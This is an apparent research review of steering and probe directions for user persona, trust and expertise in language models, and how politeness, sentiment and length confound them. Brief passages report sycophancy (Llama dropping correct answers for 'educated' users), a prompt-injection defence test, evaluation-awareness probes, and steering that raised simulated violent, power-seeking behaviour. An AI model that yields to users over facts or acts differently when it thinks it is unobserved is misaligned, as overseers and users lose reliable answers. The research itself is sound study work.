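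A direction that contains "Yes" would presumably pass this check without representing a user, because "true" and "Yes" both affirm. The check covered 12 personas, not including coffee, and the researchers asked only about each direction's own persona. They could have separated the explanations by adding the altruism direction and asking whether the user is selfish. This should make "false" more likely if the direction represents an altruistic user, but "true" more likely if it mainly pushes toward affirmation.

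Steering can push a model toward "yes" even when the direction was built without using "yes". Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, added directions for concepts such as "dust" and "trumpets" to a small Llama model and asked whether it detected an injected thought. With strong steering at the first layer, the model's score for "yes" rose by 3.19 relative to "no", which looked like detection. But it rose by 3.22 when they asked questions whose answer is plainly no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999. Steering at layers about a quarter of the way up the model or higher instead shifted the score slightly toward "no" on average.

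Other experiments found no general push toward "yes". *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports none for Claude Opus 4.1 on unrelated questions, and *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that steering Qwen and Llama models mostly favoured "no". *Latent Introspection* (2026) found shifts below 0.2% on questions with clear answers, but up to 8% on ambiguous ones, and whether a user who has typed only "Hi" is altruistic is very ambiguous. These experiments also used concept directions, which lack the "Yes" minus "No" difference that every persona direction contains. For both reasons, they don't rule out a push toward "true" in the persona study.

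### Whether the model becomes more charitable about motives

The researchers also argue that persona directions work by changing how the model interprets a request. They used Patchscopes, a technique that copies an activation from one prompt into another and lets the model continue from there, putting the activation into words. The model described innocent motives for harmful requests after they subtracted the selfishness direction, and more often sinister ones after they added it.

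To measure this, they had the model complete a sentence about the user's motives and compared the probabilities of "good" and "bad". "Good" was more likely relative to "bad" when they subtracted the selfishness direction than when they added it. This is better evidence than the true-or-false check because any effect of the answer format would probably go the other way. Adding the selfishness direction also pushes the model toward "Yes", which has more in common with "good" than with "bad". So the result probably comes from the meaning of selfishness.

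It is less clear whether the model reinterprets the request. The researchers added the direction and copied the activation at the same layer, so the model did no further processing of the request before the copy. They then inserted the original activation plus the direction into the second prompt. The result shows that the model turns the selfishness direction into words about bad motives, but not that a steered model interprets the request more charitably before answering or refusing. Showing that would require reading an activation from a later layer.

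There are also general reasons to doubt such verbal descriptions. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested Patchscopes on questions that earlier work had used to evaluate it. A Llama model that saw only the original text answered 64% correctly, compared with 38% for Patchscopes, so a correct description need not reveal anything beyond the text. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that methods of this type still tend to produce vague or invented descriptions. These problems affect the individual descriptions more than the comparison between "good" and "bad", because the researchers used the same request whether they added or subtracted the direction.

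The direction could also represent general approval or disapproval rather than a judgement about the user. Subtracting the selfishness direction might then make "good" more likely after any sentence that calls for an evaluation. The researchers could check this by having the model complete "The soup tastes" in the same way, and by repeating both this sentence and the original one with the coffee direction.

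## Directions for trusted and expert users, and what they control for

Ghandeharioun and colleagues kept the user's tone out of their directions by pairing the same question with opposite answers. Researchers who want a direction for trust or expertise more often contrast messages from two kinds of user, so the direction can also capture the users' tone. Some have removed one confound, usually a difference in how the assistant replies, but they have focused much less on the politeness, sentiment and length of the users' messages.

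### A trust direction from conversations that all end in refusal

One researcher looked for a trust direction in two small open chatbots, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A larger model wrote conversations in which users wanted restricted information, such as medical records, or help with technology that people can misuse. Some of the users were responsible and others were manipulative. The researcher trained a linear probe on the activation at the end of the user's last message and used its weights as the direction.

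In the first dataset of 1,200 conversations, the assistant helped the trusted users and refused the manipulative ones. A probe could sort these conversations by detecting whether the assistant had been refusing, without detecting anything about the user. To prevent this, the researcher made a second dataset of the same size in which the assistant refused everyone, so earlier refusals no longer distinguish the two kinds of user.

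The second dataset leaves at least three other differences in place. One is that the assistant acknowledges that the trusted user is trustworthy and then refuses anyway. If this happens before the user's last message, the probe can detect the assistant's judgment from the text.

The trust direction may also include the model's own inclination to refuse. Just before Llama replies, its activations presumably begin to reflect whether it will help. Writing refusals into every conversation changes the text, but Llama may still be more inclined to help the trusted user, and the direction would then include that inclination. The researcher tried to remove it by subtracting the part of the trust direction along a refusal direction. The remainder had much the same effects, although this kind of subtraction can leave related information behind.

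The third difference is how the users write. Refusing both users does not equalise the politeness, sentiment or length of their messages, and the researcher reports no attempt to match them. We can't guess which user would be more polite. A manipulative user who makes threats is ruder than a responsible professional, but one who relies on flattery may be more polite. Rating the users' messages for politeness would settle this and take little work.

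Adding the direction made the models refuse harmful requests much less often, whichever dataset the direction came from. Subtracting it had little effect on how they handled harmless requests that looked suspicious. As in the worked example of politeness and refusals, the drop in refusals doesn't show which part of the direction caused it.

### Trust in the user or a rosier view of everything

The researcher also tested whether the direction changes the model's assessment of its user. The test used 90 short first-person descriptions: 30 with traits such as "principled", 30 with traits such as "deceptive", and 30 with neutral traits such as being tall or left-handed. After each description, the user asked, "do you think that I am trustworthy?"

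With the direction added, the smaller Llama model called users in all three groups trustworthy, even those who had mentioned only their appearance. It reinterpreted the bad traits as good ones. With the direction subtracted, it gave evasive answers citing a lack of evidence and didn't call anyone untrustworthy.

The verdicts on tall and left-handed people fit a trust direction, because a model that already trusts its user needs no evidence from the description, but they also fit a direction for general approval. The researcher raises this second possibility too, suggesting that the direction may make the model see any request "through rose-colored glasses".

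The evasive answers are harder to interpret. If the direction ran from distrust to trust, subtracting it should have produced distrust. It may have done so, but the model didn't tell users it distrusted them because developers train chatbots to be tactful. Alternatively, the direction may run from reluctance to willingness to commit to a favourable answer. Asking the model about someone other than the user would help distinguish these explanations, because tact matters less when the person isn't present.

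A complaint about a third person would distinguish trust in the user from general approval more clearly. Suppose a user writes that a landlord invented damage to keep a deposit, then asks whether the landlord is honest. Greater trust in the user should lower the model's rating of the landlord's honesty, while greater approval of everything should raise it.

Further training can make a model distrust particular targets, without the use of a contrastive direction. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B on documents about how people use AI. All the documents came from the same 1,625 scenarios, but in one set most users wanted to help others and in another most wanted to exploit them. The copies then played a game in which they had $10 and could send some of it to another player. The amount sent was tripled, and the other player could return a share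 or keep it all.

The copy that had read about exploitative users sent an average of $0.08 to a person with a record of ten exploitative exchanges, but $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided how much came back. The copy that had read about helpful users also sent more to the device, but the gap was much smaller, with $5.4 going to the device and $4.3 to the person. A generally negative mood would have lowered both amounts. Kumar and colleagues also steered the models along emotion-related directions, and the difference in trust between the copies largely remained. In a second model, OLMo-3.1-32B, the distrustful copy showed a smaller gap, sending $1.5 to the person and $3.5 to the device.

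The same game could test a trust direction. If the direction represents trust in people, adding it should raise the amount sent to a person by more than the amount sent to a device.

In *Do You Trust Me?*, Yeo, Churina and Jaidka (2026) trained probes on 1,400 accounts of personal experiences with products that human readers had rated for trustworthiness. They trained a separate probe on each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. The best probe was 66.5% accurate in Llama 3.1 8B, 61.8% in Qwen 2.5 7B and 66.9% in Mistral 7B. They could also readily decode joy, fairness and certainty from the same activations, so the trust probes may partly be detecting how pleased or how sure the writer was. The paper doesn't test whether the probes still work on accounts that are equally joyful.

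These accuracies also overstate the signal, because each is the highest from roughly a thousand probes. The test set was 280 accounts, one fifth of the total. If the labels were evenly balanced and no probe had learned anything, the best of a thousand independent probes would score close to 60% by luck. Neighbouring heads carry similar information, which lowers that figure somewhat. The signal is probably real, since it is still present after each layer has finished its processing, but it is weak. People who write about a purchase give fewer clues to their trustworthiness than role-players instructed to be manipulative.

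### The same user with two different replies

*TrustMI* (Lasnier, Froger and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of the user's tone by keeping the user's messages the same and varying the reply. A language model wrote 2,000 conversations that end with the user's message, each with two possible replies. Both replies help and neither refuses, but only one relies on something the user has claimed.

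In one conversation, the assistant gives 13 newton metres as the tightening torque for some car bolts, and the user answers that the manufacturer has emailed a new figure of 18. The assistant accepts 18 in the trusting reply, but in the distrusting reply it says to stay with 13 unless the updated sheet confirms 18. As with the yes/no questions, every word before the reply is the same, so the user's style can't differ. The replies are also similar in length, averaging 165 words for the trusting ones and 174 for the distrusting ones.

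The researchers trained one vector for each layer instead of subtracting averages. They trained the vectors so that adding them made the trusting reply more probable and subtracting them made the distrusting reply more probable. On 200 conversations kept out of training, steering shifted the replies of all six models in both directions. Another language model judged the replies and agreed with human raters on 78% of 60 sampled comparisons.

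The remaining confound is the style of the replies. The distrusting reply about the bolts contains a condition, so a vector that made the model hedge would favour it regardless of how the model represents the user. Lasnier and colleagues acknowledge that their vectors may include doubt, or *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users to please them. They compared the vectors with a refusal direction and a sycophancy direction in the three smaller models, and the average cosine similarities were all below 0.02 in absolute value.

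Low cosine similarity is weak evidence here, because two directions can be almost at right angles and still have similar effects. In the same paper, Lasnier and colleagues trained one set of vectors to act on the user's message and another to act on the reply. Both sets changed how trusting the replies were to a similar degree, yet the cosine similarities between them ranged only from −0.06 to 0.17. The researchers recognised this problem and also steered with the refusal and sycophancy directions, neither of which reproduced the effects of the trust vectors. This comparison is useful but uneven, because they applied those two directions at a single layer and the trust vectors at every layer, and a trust vector limited to one layer also had weaker effects.

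Better evidence that the vectors do more than make the model doubtful in general comes from tests where an attacker had hidden an instruction in a tool's output. Lowering trust protected the model when the researchers applied the vectors to the tool's output as well as the user's messages, but not when they applied them only to the user's messages. A vector that only made the model more doubtful should have helped in both cases. The researchers infer that the vectors control how much the model relies on whichever source they are added to.

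Because the user's words are the same within each pair, the pairs show what a model does when it relies on a user, but not how it decides which users to rely on. A vector trained to change replies may also work poorly for scoring prompts. Still, the design makes it useful to compare how polite and rude users score on the vectors. The user's tone couldn't enter the vectors through the training pairs, so if polite users score higher, the connection between politeness and trust probably comes from the model. For a direction built from trusted and manipulative users, the same result could just reflect how someone wrote the prompts.

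### Statements of expertise

In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) computed a contrastive expertise direction in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B from sentences they wrote by hand. Expert users said things like "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and beginners said things like "I'm just starting to learn about this topic." The sentences mention no particular profession.

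To measure the direction's effect, they gave the models questions from 20 professions and computed the reading level of the answers. One of their two measures was the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which uses words per sentence and syllables per word to estimate the years of schooling a reader needs. Adding the direction raised the reading level, and subtracting the direction lowered it.

A direction that contained complex language would do the same, since reading level is a property of style. As a rough check, we can compare the two example sentences using the Flesch–Kincaid formula. Both have eight words, but the expert's has ten syllables and the beginner's has eleven, giving grades of 2.3 and 3.8. The beginner's sentence is slightly harder to read, so for this pair neither length nor complexity explains why the expert side would lead to more difficult answers. The sentences do differ in confidence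 and in whether the speaker describes an achievement or a first attempt. Fuentes and Mueller don't report whether the full sets match in length or sentiment.

Asking for text that someone else will read would test the style explanation. If an expert asks for a bedtime story for a four-year-old, the story should still be simple. Adding a direction that represents the user's expertise should therefore change the story very little, while adding one that represents complex language should make it harder to read.

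#### A developer with a coding question

In a second check, Fuentes and Mueller kept the question the same and added a sentence naming a relevant job, such as "For reference, I am a developer", or the same sentence with an unrelated job. The score was higher with the relevant job for nearly all the professions. Tone and format were the same in both versions, and length was nearly the same, so this is good evidence that the direction responds to more than style.

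However, the direction may be responding to how well the job fits the question. "Developer" is more predictable than "carpenter" after a question about code, no matter who the developer is. "My brother is a developer" would fit just as well but would be little evidence of the user's own expertise. If that sentence raised the score as much, the direction would be tracking the topic.

The researchers also changed only the user's stated gender, race or income. The expertise score often changed, while the reading level of the answers hardly varied with race or gender. They interpret this as a hidden bias, in which the model represents some groups as less competent but its answers don't reflect this. That may be right, but a direction that partly encoded something other than expertise would produce the same pattern. A word such as "Hispanic" could change the score through an unrelated component,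 and the answers would stay the same because the model's estimate of the user's expertise hadn't changed. To support the claim of bias, a study would need to show that these particular shifts in the score affect how the model treats the user.

#### Hiring decisions

Fuentes and Mueller then gave the models CVs and asked whether to hire the candidate. The table shows the percentage they hired.

| Model | Expertise direction added | No steering | Expertise direction subtracted |
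|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 74.6 | 49.6 | 24.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78.4 | 78.4 | 52.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98.9 | 95.3 | 41.2 |

A direction built from statements that begin with "I" changed how the models judged the person on the CV, who is not the user. The direction is therefore not specific to the user, and it may represent competence in general. However, the models had to answer "Yes" or "No", so a direction that simply made "Yes" more likely would also raise the hiring rate. The paper doesn't report a version in which "Yes" means rejection.

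The candidates Llama rejected had slightly higher expertise scores than those it accepted (0.17 against 0.16). Directions for other good qualities also affected its decisions. Adding a direction for collaboration or adaptability raised its hiring rate to 100%, while subtracting the direction lowered the rate to 85.4% for collaboration and 88.5% for adaptability. Most of the directions for work-related qualities, including expertise, had high cosine similarities with one another, as we would expect if they shared a component for describing someone favourably.

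The directions for experience and reliability don't fit this explanation. Both are good qualities, but they were much less similar to the other directions. It is odd that "experience" is so far from a direction built on having studied a topic for years. Differences in how the researchers wrote the sentences might be responsible, so comparing the sentence sets would be a sensible first step.

### Expertise without any statement about the user

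A user's expertise can also be apparent from the question. Another researcher trained probes on 400 questions that ChatGPT wrote about 50 Python tasks in the voices of experts and novices. Each task had questions in both voices, and the researcher told ChatGPT not to mention experience or difficulty. This removes differences in topic and stops the probes from relying on phrases such as "I'm a beginner". Vocabulary, confidence and length can still differ between experts and novices, and may differ more because ChatGPT had to convey expertise indirectly.

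A probe on Gemma-2-9B identified the kind of user with 88% accuracy. With roughly 80 test questions, the margin of error is about 7 points. On a separate set of 20 questions, the probe was right every time and the model was right 16 times when the researcher asked it, but that difference could be chance.

Several results suggest that the probe learned wording:

- The probe classified a prompt made up only of punctuation as coming from an expert, with complete confidence.
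- Probes on the earliest layers were already very accurate, even though those layers have done little processing. The researcher suspected that they were using length or common words.
- At the earliest layer, the token closest to the probe's weights was "strategy". On the novice side, the closest feature was one for emotional expression and personal reflection, though the similarities were low.

The emotional feature is a small sign that novices in the dataset may have sounded more frustrated than experts. A novice whose code fails may well be upset, but an expert with a deadline can be too.

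The probe's readings also differed from the model's behaviour in longer conversations. After an opening message that presented the user as a novice, the probe classified the user as an expert after one expert-sounding follow-up, but the model's behaviour changed much more slowly. In another conversation, the model still labelled the user a novice after each of four increasingly expert-sounding questions. Steering toward "expert" made the answers less wordy, but never led the model to choose the more advanced of two programming techniques for a user it had identified as a novice.

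The simplest explanation is that the probe responds to the style of the latest message, while the model's estimate depends on the whole conversation. Alternatively, the mismatch could be technical, because the researcher trained the probes on the base version of Gemma and applied them to the chat version, which might represent the user differently. Retraining the probes on whole conversations with the chat version would help decide between these explanations.

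### When a user insists on the wrong answer

*Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you're educated* describes an experiment that steered Llama-2-13b-chat without changing the text of the conversation. The model had correctly answered a school arithmetic problem, and the user replied that they were "quite sure" of a different answer. The experimenter steered the model along the Harvard group's direction for the user's education and counted how often it accepted the user's answer. In a second experiment, the model had made a mistake and the user was right.

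| Steering | Accepted the user's wrong answer | Accepted the user's right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 86% |
| Toward an educated user | 97% | 99.5% |
| Toward an uneducated user | 39% | 64% |
| Random direction | No change | 85% |

The first experiment used 1,000 problems, so these effects are far too large to be chance.

One reader defended the behaviour in a comment on the post, arguing that a coding assistant should give way more readily to a skilled programmer. The post's reply is that the user gives no reasons and the model could check the arithmetic itself. The model's replies were shorter when it took the user to be educated, which suggests that it wasn't checking.

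Steering toward an uneducated user lowered acceptance by similar amounts whether the user was wrong (23 points) or right (22 points). This could mean that the model gave less weight to an uneducated user's word, or that it simply became less agreeable. The experiment did not include a direction for agreement, confidence or formal style as a comparison.

This is a concern because the direction comes from role-played conversations in which, as Garg found, a word count predicts the user's education almost perfectly. If the educated role-players wrote more formally and sounded more certain, adding the direction could make the user's "quite sure" seem more authoritative without changing the model's estimate of their education.

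An experimenter could attribute the wrong answer to someone else, as in "My nephew is quite sure the answer is 22, but I haven't checked". The user's education gives little reason to believe the nephew, so if the direction still made the model much more likely to accept the answer, that would suggest it increases agreeableness. The experimenter could also replace "quite sure" with "I might be wrong, but". If the direction works by making the user sound more certain, its effect should depend on how certain the user already sounds.

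### Emotion as part of the user

*User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models* (ICML 2026) treats emotion as part of the persona, whereas the work discussed so far treats it as something to remove from a direction. The paper describes users by their knowledge, intent, emotion and belief, each divided into narrower categories, and finds that a model represents these in *subspaces*. A direction gives each user one score, while a subspace contains several directions and so gives each user several scores. Scores along directions within these subspaces predicted whether the model would refuse a prompt, and changing the activations along these directions changed the profile that the model inferred for its user.

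The paper also reports that the personas don't all share one general user direction. The four directions Holmov and colleagues built pointed almost the same way, but their largely adversarial data could have produced that result even if the model can represent the attributes separately.

Whether emotion is a confound depends on what the researcher claims a direction represents. A user's distress is part of what a direction representing the *user* should capture, but it confounds a claim about the user's *trustworthiness*, because honest and dishonest people can both be distressed. Expertise also confounds a claim about trustworthiness when it differs between trusted and suspicious users, as it did between the chemistry teacher and the curt stranger. Researchers therefore need to name the attribute they are measuring before deciding what to hold constant.

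This doesn't make sentiment part of the persona. A user who writes "The film was a miserable failure" expresses negative sentiment but may be content. Length and answer format are more clearly separate from the persona, though they may be evidence about the user.

Subspaces could also make emotion easier to separate from intent. A single score may not distinguish a distressed honest user from a calm dishonest one. If emotion and intent are scored separately, a researcher can test whether refusals still depend on intent among equally distressed users. But a direction inside a subspace is also derived from prompts and can encode their surface features. Even if it predicts refusals, it could still reflect those features, since grammatical form also predicts refusals.

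### Which surface features the studies controlled

The table covers only the prompts researchers used to build each direction. It excludes prompts used only for testing, because a well-controlled test can't remove a confound already in the direction. The first four features refer to what the user or reviewer wrote. Answer format also covers the assistant's replies where the prompts include them. "Not reported" means that the researchers describe no attempt to match the two sets on that feature, though the sets may still have been similar.

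| Direction or probe | Politeness | Formality | Sentiment | Length | Answer format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no persona questions (Ghandeharioun and colleagues) | Controlled | Controlled | Controlled | Controlled | Partly controlled |
| Trusted and manipulative users, both refused | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Partly controlled |
| Trusting and distrusting replies (Lasnier and colleagues) | Controlled | Controlled | Controlled | Controlled | Partly controlled |
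| Trustworthiness of reviewers (Yeo and colleagues) | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Controlled |
| Statements of expertise (Fuentes and Mueller) | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Controlled |
| Expert and novice Python questions | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Partly controlled |
| Education, from role-played conversations (*Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you're educated*) | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

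## How to write prompts that differ in the user and not in the style

Researchers can use two techniques to keep tone out of a direction built from the messages of two kinds of user. A *matched pair* is two prompts with different personas but the same chosen surface features. A *crossed design* pairs every persona with every tone across a set of prompts. Matching suits features that a researcher can make equal, such as length, while crossing suits features that vary a lot among real users, such as politeness.

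Building a set that uses both takes seven steps:

1. Choose a request and keep its wording the same for every user.
2. Add a statement about the user, in a template where only one phrase changes with the persona.
3. Check that the versions match in token count, sentence type and the position of the statement.
4. Write each version in several tones.
5. Repeat with other templates, and have more than one person or model write them.
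6. Set some templates aside for testing.
7. Audit the set with human raters and a wording-only classifier.

### One request and one changed phrase

The courteous teacher and the curt stranger asked about the same chemicals, but almost everything else about their messages differed. In a better pair, both users ask the same harmless question, such as "What do buyers usually check?", after different introductions. The trusted user writes "I am selling my car and plan to reveal its faults," and the suspicious user writes "I am selling my car and plan to hide its faults." The prompts differ by one word, which changes what the user intends to do with the answer.

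Both statements are eleven-word declarative sentences that come before the question. Researchers should also count the tokens with the model's tokenizer, because it may split a less common word into several pieces. Klerings and colleagues found that models can refuse commands more often than questions with the same meaning, so sentence type matters. Position may matter too. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models showed more bias when the user's description was in the system message than in the user's own message.

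Every prompt should also call for the same form of answer. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) reports that a probe on Qwen3-14B could perfectly separate types of reasoning task by input format alone. It recommends giving every task type the same layout, number of answer options and mix of vocabulary.

Templates don't work for messages real users have already written, but a researcher can still match the distribution of a feature, such as length, across two sets of messages. Devbunova sorted the benchmark questions into 30 bands by length, then drew as many everyday messages from each band as it had questions.

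### Every user in every tone

A matched pair has only one tone, so a direction built from neutral users may not work for polite or curt ones. The next step is to write each user in both a polite and a curt tone. In the car example, a six-word command between the statement and the question sets the tone.

| | Polite | Curt |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | "I am selling my car and plan to reveal its faults. Please answer whenever you have time. What do buyers usually check?" | "I am selling my car and plan to reveal its faults. Just answer and stop wasting time. What do buyers usually check?" |
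| Suspicious | "I am selling my car and plan to hide its faults. Please answer whenever you have time. What do buyers usually check?" | "I am selling my car and plan to hide its faults. Just answer and stop wasting time. What do buyers usually check?" |

Each prompt has 22 words and ends with the same question, so the last activation always comes from the same word.

Keeping the length constant takes care. *Mind Your Tone* (2026) adds a polite or rude sentence before each question but adds nothing to the neutral version, so length changes along with tone. Rewrites by a language model can have the same problem. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) instructs the model to write polite texts "with greetings or gratitude" and impolite ones that are "direct, curt, or somewhat rude", which will tend to make the polite versions longer.

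From the average activation for each kind of prompt, we can calculate three quantities:

persona effect = ½ [(trusted polite − suspicious polite) + (trusted curt − suspicious curt)]

tone effect = ½ [(trusted polite − trusted curt) + (suspicious polite − suspicious curt)]

interaction = ½ [(trusted polite − suspicious polite) − (trusted curt − suspicious curt)]

The persona effect is the direction we want because it compares trusted and suspicious users only within the same tone. In the earlier two-number example, the four averages are (1, 2) for trusted users who are polite, (0, 2) for suspicious users who are polite, (1, 0) for trusted users who are curt and (0, 0) for suspicious users who are curt. The persona effect is (1, 0), the tone effect is (0, 2) and the interaction is zero.

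A study without crossing usually has only the polite trusted users and the curt suspicious ones. Its direction is exactly the persona effect plus the tone effect, because the other two groups cancel in the sum:

persona effect + tone effect = ½ [2 × trusted polite − 2 × suspicious curt] = trusted polite − suspicious curt

In the example, this is (1, 0) + (0, 2) = (1, 2), the direction that was mostly politeness. The equation is plain algebra, so it holds regardless of how the model combines persona and tone.

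The interaction measures how much the persona effect depends on tone. If courtesy makes a dishonest seller seem more calculating, the suspicious polite average might be (−0.4, 2). The gap between trusted and suspicious users is then 1.4 among polite users and 1 among curt ones. The persona effect is (1.2, 0) and the interaction is (0.2, 0). When the interaction is large, researchers should report a separate persona direction for each tone, because the average may describe neither tone well.

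With crossing, the trust that a model infers from tone now counts as part of the tone effect. Suppose each unit of politeness raises the model's trust estimate by 0.25, as in the earlier example. The persona effect stays at (1, 0), but the tone effect becomes (0.5, 2), and the two have a cosine similarity of 0.24. A positive cosine in real data would weakly suggest that the model treats tone as evidence about the user, although a shared component such as general approval could also produce one.

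These formulas first average within each of the four groups. Pooling all the trusted prompts gives the same answer only if the groups are equally large. With 150 polite and 50 curt prompts for trusted users, and 50 polite and 150 curt for suspicious users, pooling leaves half of the tone effect in the result. A researcher who discards a faulty prompt should discard all four versions of it so that the groups stay the same size.

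Most real users are blunt rather than polite or rude, so a blunt tone is worth adding to the other two. The persona effect is then the gap between trusted and suspicious users, averaged over the three tones.

### The same formulas in a dispute about graders

A discussion of a 2026 steering experiment applied this decomposition to a different contrast. The experimenters gave Qwen3.6-27B prompts saying that either a script or a person would grade the answer. Steering toward the script made the model more willing to take violent actions in simulated scenarios.

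One reader noticed that some of the prompts differed in the grading criterion as well as the grader. The script checked for a correct answer, while the person judged overall quality. The reader wrote 48 tasks in all four combinations of grader and criterion and computed the effect of each separately. The original direction had a cosine similarity of 0.66 with the grader effect and 0.76 with the criterion effect, so it contained a good deal of both.

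The two parts also affected behaviour differently when the reader removed their overlap and steered with each one. On a 100-point scale, the model's power-seeking score was 19 without steering. It rose to 42 with the part for who was grading and fell to 13 with the part for what the grader rewarded. Steering with a random direction gave 24, a change almost as large as the fall, so only the rise is large enough to interpret. These were quick tests on one model, but they show that when contrasting prompts differ in two ways, it can be unclear which difference affects the behaviour.

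### How many templates, and who writes them

Adding more requests helps little if every prompt describes the user in the same words. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured this for directions meant to detect whether a model is being tested. Noël wrote six ways to present a task as a test and six to present it as ordinary use, and put identical task text in all 36 combinations.

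Two directions built from the same pair of wordings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, so a single task was enough to recover a pair's direction almost perfectly. Directions built from different pairs averaged only 0.37. A persona study with 200 requests and one identity statement could therefore measure that statement's effect very precisely and still estimate the persona direction poorly.

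We can use Noël's figures to estimate how many wordings a study needs on each side. About 27% of the variance in the directions was common to all the wordings, and nearly all the rest was specific to the wording on one side or the other. If two teams each chose one wording per side, their directions would have an expected cosine similarity of about 0.27. With six wordings per side it would be about 0.70, and with nine about 0.77. Identity statements may vary less than Noël's wordings did, so these numbers are only a guide. Noël also estimates that ranking models by their scores takes about nine wordings, on a generous assumption about how much the models differ.

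Ten templates, each with five requests and four versions of each request, make 200 prompts. More than one person or language model should write them, since Garg's word-count classifier had partly learned how GPT-3.5 plays each kind of user. Weeber and colleagues also cite a comparison in which personas written by language models contained excessive racial markers. Each writer has to write the same number of prompts for each of the four groups. If one model wrote the trusted users and another wrote the suspicious ones, the direction could separate the two models' writing habits rather than the two kinds of user.

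Researchers should hold out whole templates for testing, for instance three of the ten. If they hold out random prompts, phrases from the training prompts, such as "plan to hide its faults", will also appear in the test set, and a direction that only detects such a phrase will pass. Similarly, holding out all the prompts from one writer tests whether the direction depends on writers' habits.

### Cheerful wrongdoers and grieving innocents

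Sentiment is hard to match because a clear description of malicious intent is negative in meaning. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) uses 40 malicious and 40 benign request templates to study refusals. The malicious ones contain words such as "mock", "attack" and "belittle", and the benign ones words such as "lighthearted" and "harmless". A direction built from these templates would separate unpleasant words from pleasant ones, whether or not the model represented the user's intent.

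Prompts that make the same request can still differ in sentiment. For example, *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) pairs two scenarios with the same question about how to make fire without matches. In one, a camper wants to learn survival skills for fun. In the other, someone plans a crime and may need to destroy the evidence.

Careful wording helps a little. "The gearbox slips after ten minutes, so I am offering five-minute test drives" describes a dishonest plan without criticizing it. Changing "five" to "twenty" makes the plan honest. A word-level sentiment score would be the same for both sentences, but a person who understood them would still think worse of the first seller. A model that understands them may represent that disapproval, while a weaker model may miss the implication and represent no difference in trust.

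Since word choice can't equalise the meaning, the practical answer is to vary the user's mood separately from the user's intent. In the car example, "I am having a wonderful week" or "I am having a dreadful week" could replace the command that sets the tone. The set should also include freer examples:

- **A cheerful wrongdoer:** "It's a glorious morning, and I can't wait to sell this car before anyone notices the cracked engine."
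- **A grieving innocent:** "My father died on Sunday. I'm selling his car and want buyers to know that the engine is cracked."
- **An angry innocent:** "This useless car has ruined my month, and I'm warning every buyer about the engine."

The earlier formulas then apply with mood in place of tone. Crossing removes the average difference in the users' moods, but the dishonest plans are still morally worse than the honest ones. To check whether the direction only detects talk of wrongdoing, researchers can add prompts from victims, such as "I bought a car and the seller hid its faults." A victim mentions the same wrongdoing without planning any, so a direction for the user's intent should score victims differently from wrongdoers.

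A language model can write prompts from angry but innocent users if it is given the right instructions. *EVOREFUSE* (2025) has a model rewrite harmless instructions in extremely hostile language and explain why each is still harmless. It also tells the model to write prompts that a chatbot will mistake for harmful ones. This second instruction suits a study of mistaken refusals, but in a persona study it would select prompts whose innocent users appear to have harmful intent.

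Holmov and colleagues found nearly parallel directions for intent and interaction style, and a set like this could help to interpret them. If the directions were still nearly parallel in a set with equal numbers of hostile and friendly users for each intent, that would be much better evidence about the model, because a correlation between intent and style in the prompts could no longer explain the result.

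### Expertise that users state or show

Expertise is easier to match for sentiment, because "I am a pharmacist" and "I am a florist" are both neutral. But the two jobs have different associations, and a direction built from them might only separate medicine from flowers. Asking each user two questions, "How should I store insulin?" and "How should I store tulips?", makes each of them an expert once and a layperson once:

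expertise effect = ½ [(pharmacist on insulin − florist on insulin) − (pharmacist on tulips − florist on tulips)]

This has the same form as the interaction in the trust example. Each job and each question appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so anything the model associates with a job or a question alone cancels out. The result still includes how well the job fits the question, regardless of who has the job. Repeating the calculation with "My brother is a pharmacist" and "My brother is a florist" estimates that part.

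Real users more often show their expertise through vocabulary. "Does amlodipine cause peripheral oedema?" and "Does amlodipine make your ankles swell?" ask nearly the same thing about a blood pressure drug, but only the first sounds like a clinician wrote it. Technical vocabulary often comes with formal writing, so the prompt set needs experts who type in lowercase and laypeople who write carefully.

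The request is harder to keep constant when the users differ in expertise. *ExPerT* (2026) describes novices as people who may ask vague, off-topic questions, and experts as people who ask at a high level of abstraction. If that is right, giving both users the same precise question removes some of the natural evidence of expertise. Letting the questions differ keeps this evidence, but the prompts then also differ in topic and length.

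Researchers can build one set of prompts that states the user's expertise and another that implies it, then test the direction found with each set on the other. Weeber and colleagues found that the way prompts signal who the user is can change a study's conclusions. They signalled users' gender, race or age to seven models in six ways, including names, explicit statements and earlier conversations. The models' average responses were similar across the six, but the differences between demographic groups varied, and very explicit statements produced more bias than subtler signals.

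Results from Holmov and colleagues suggest that implied cues are a better starting point than explicit ones. Probes trained on explicit cues transferred poorly to natural conversations, while probes trained on natural conversations transferred better to explicit cues, scoring between 0.52 and 0.72.

### How similar the two prompts should be

Published prompt sets vary in how closely the prompts in each pair match. *Persona Non Grata* matches sentences for length, topic and syntax, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) matches 16 pairs for style, length and topic. Both let the writer choose the words, so the two prompts in a pair can still differ in sentiment. This is an obvious risk for a trait such as agreeableness, which has a pleasant and an unpleasant end.

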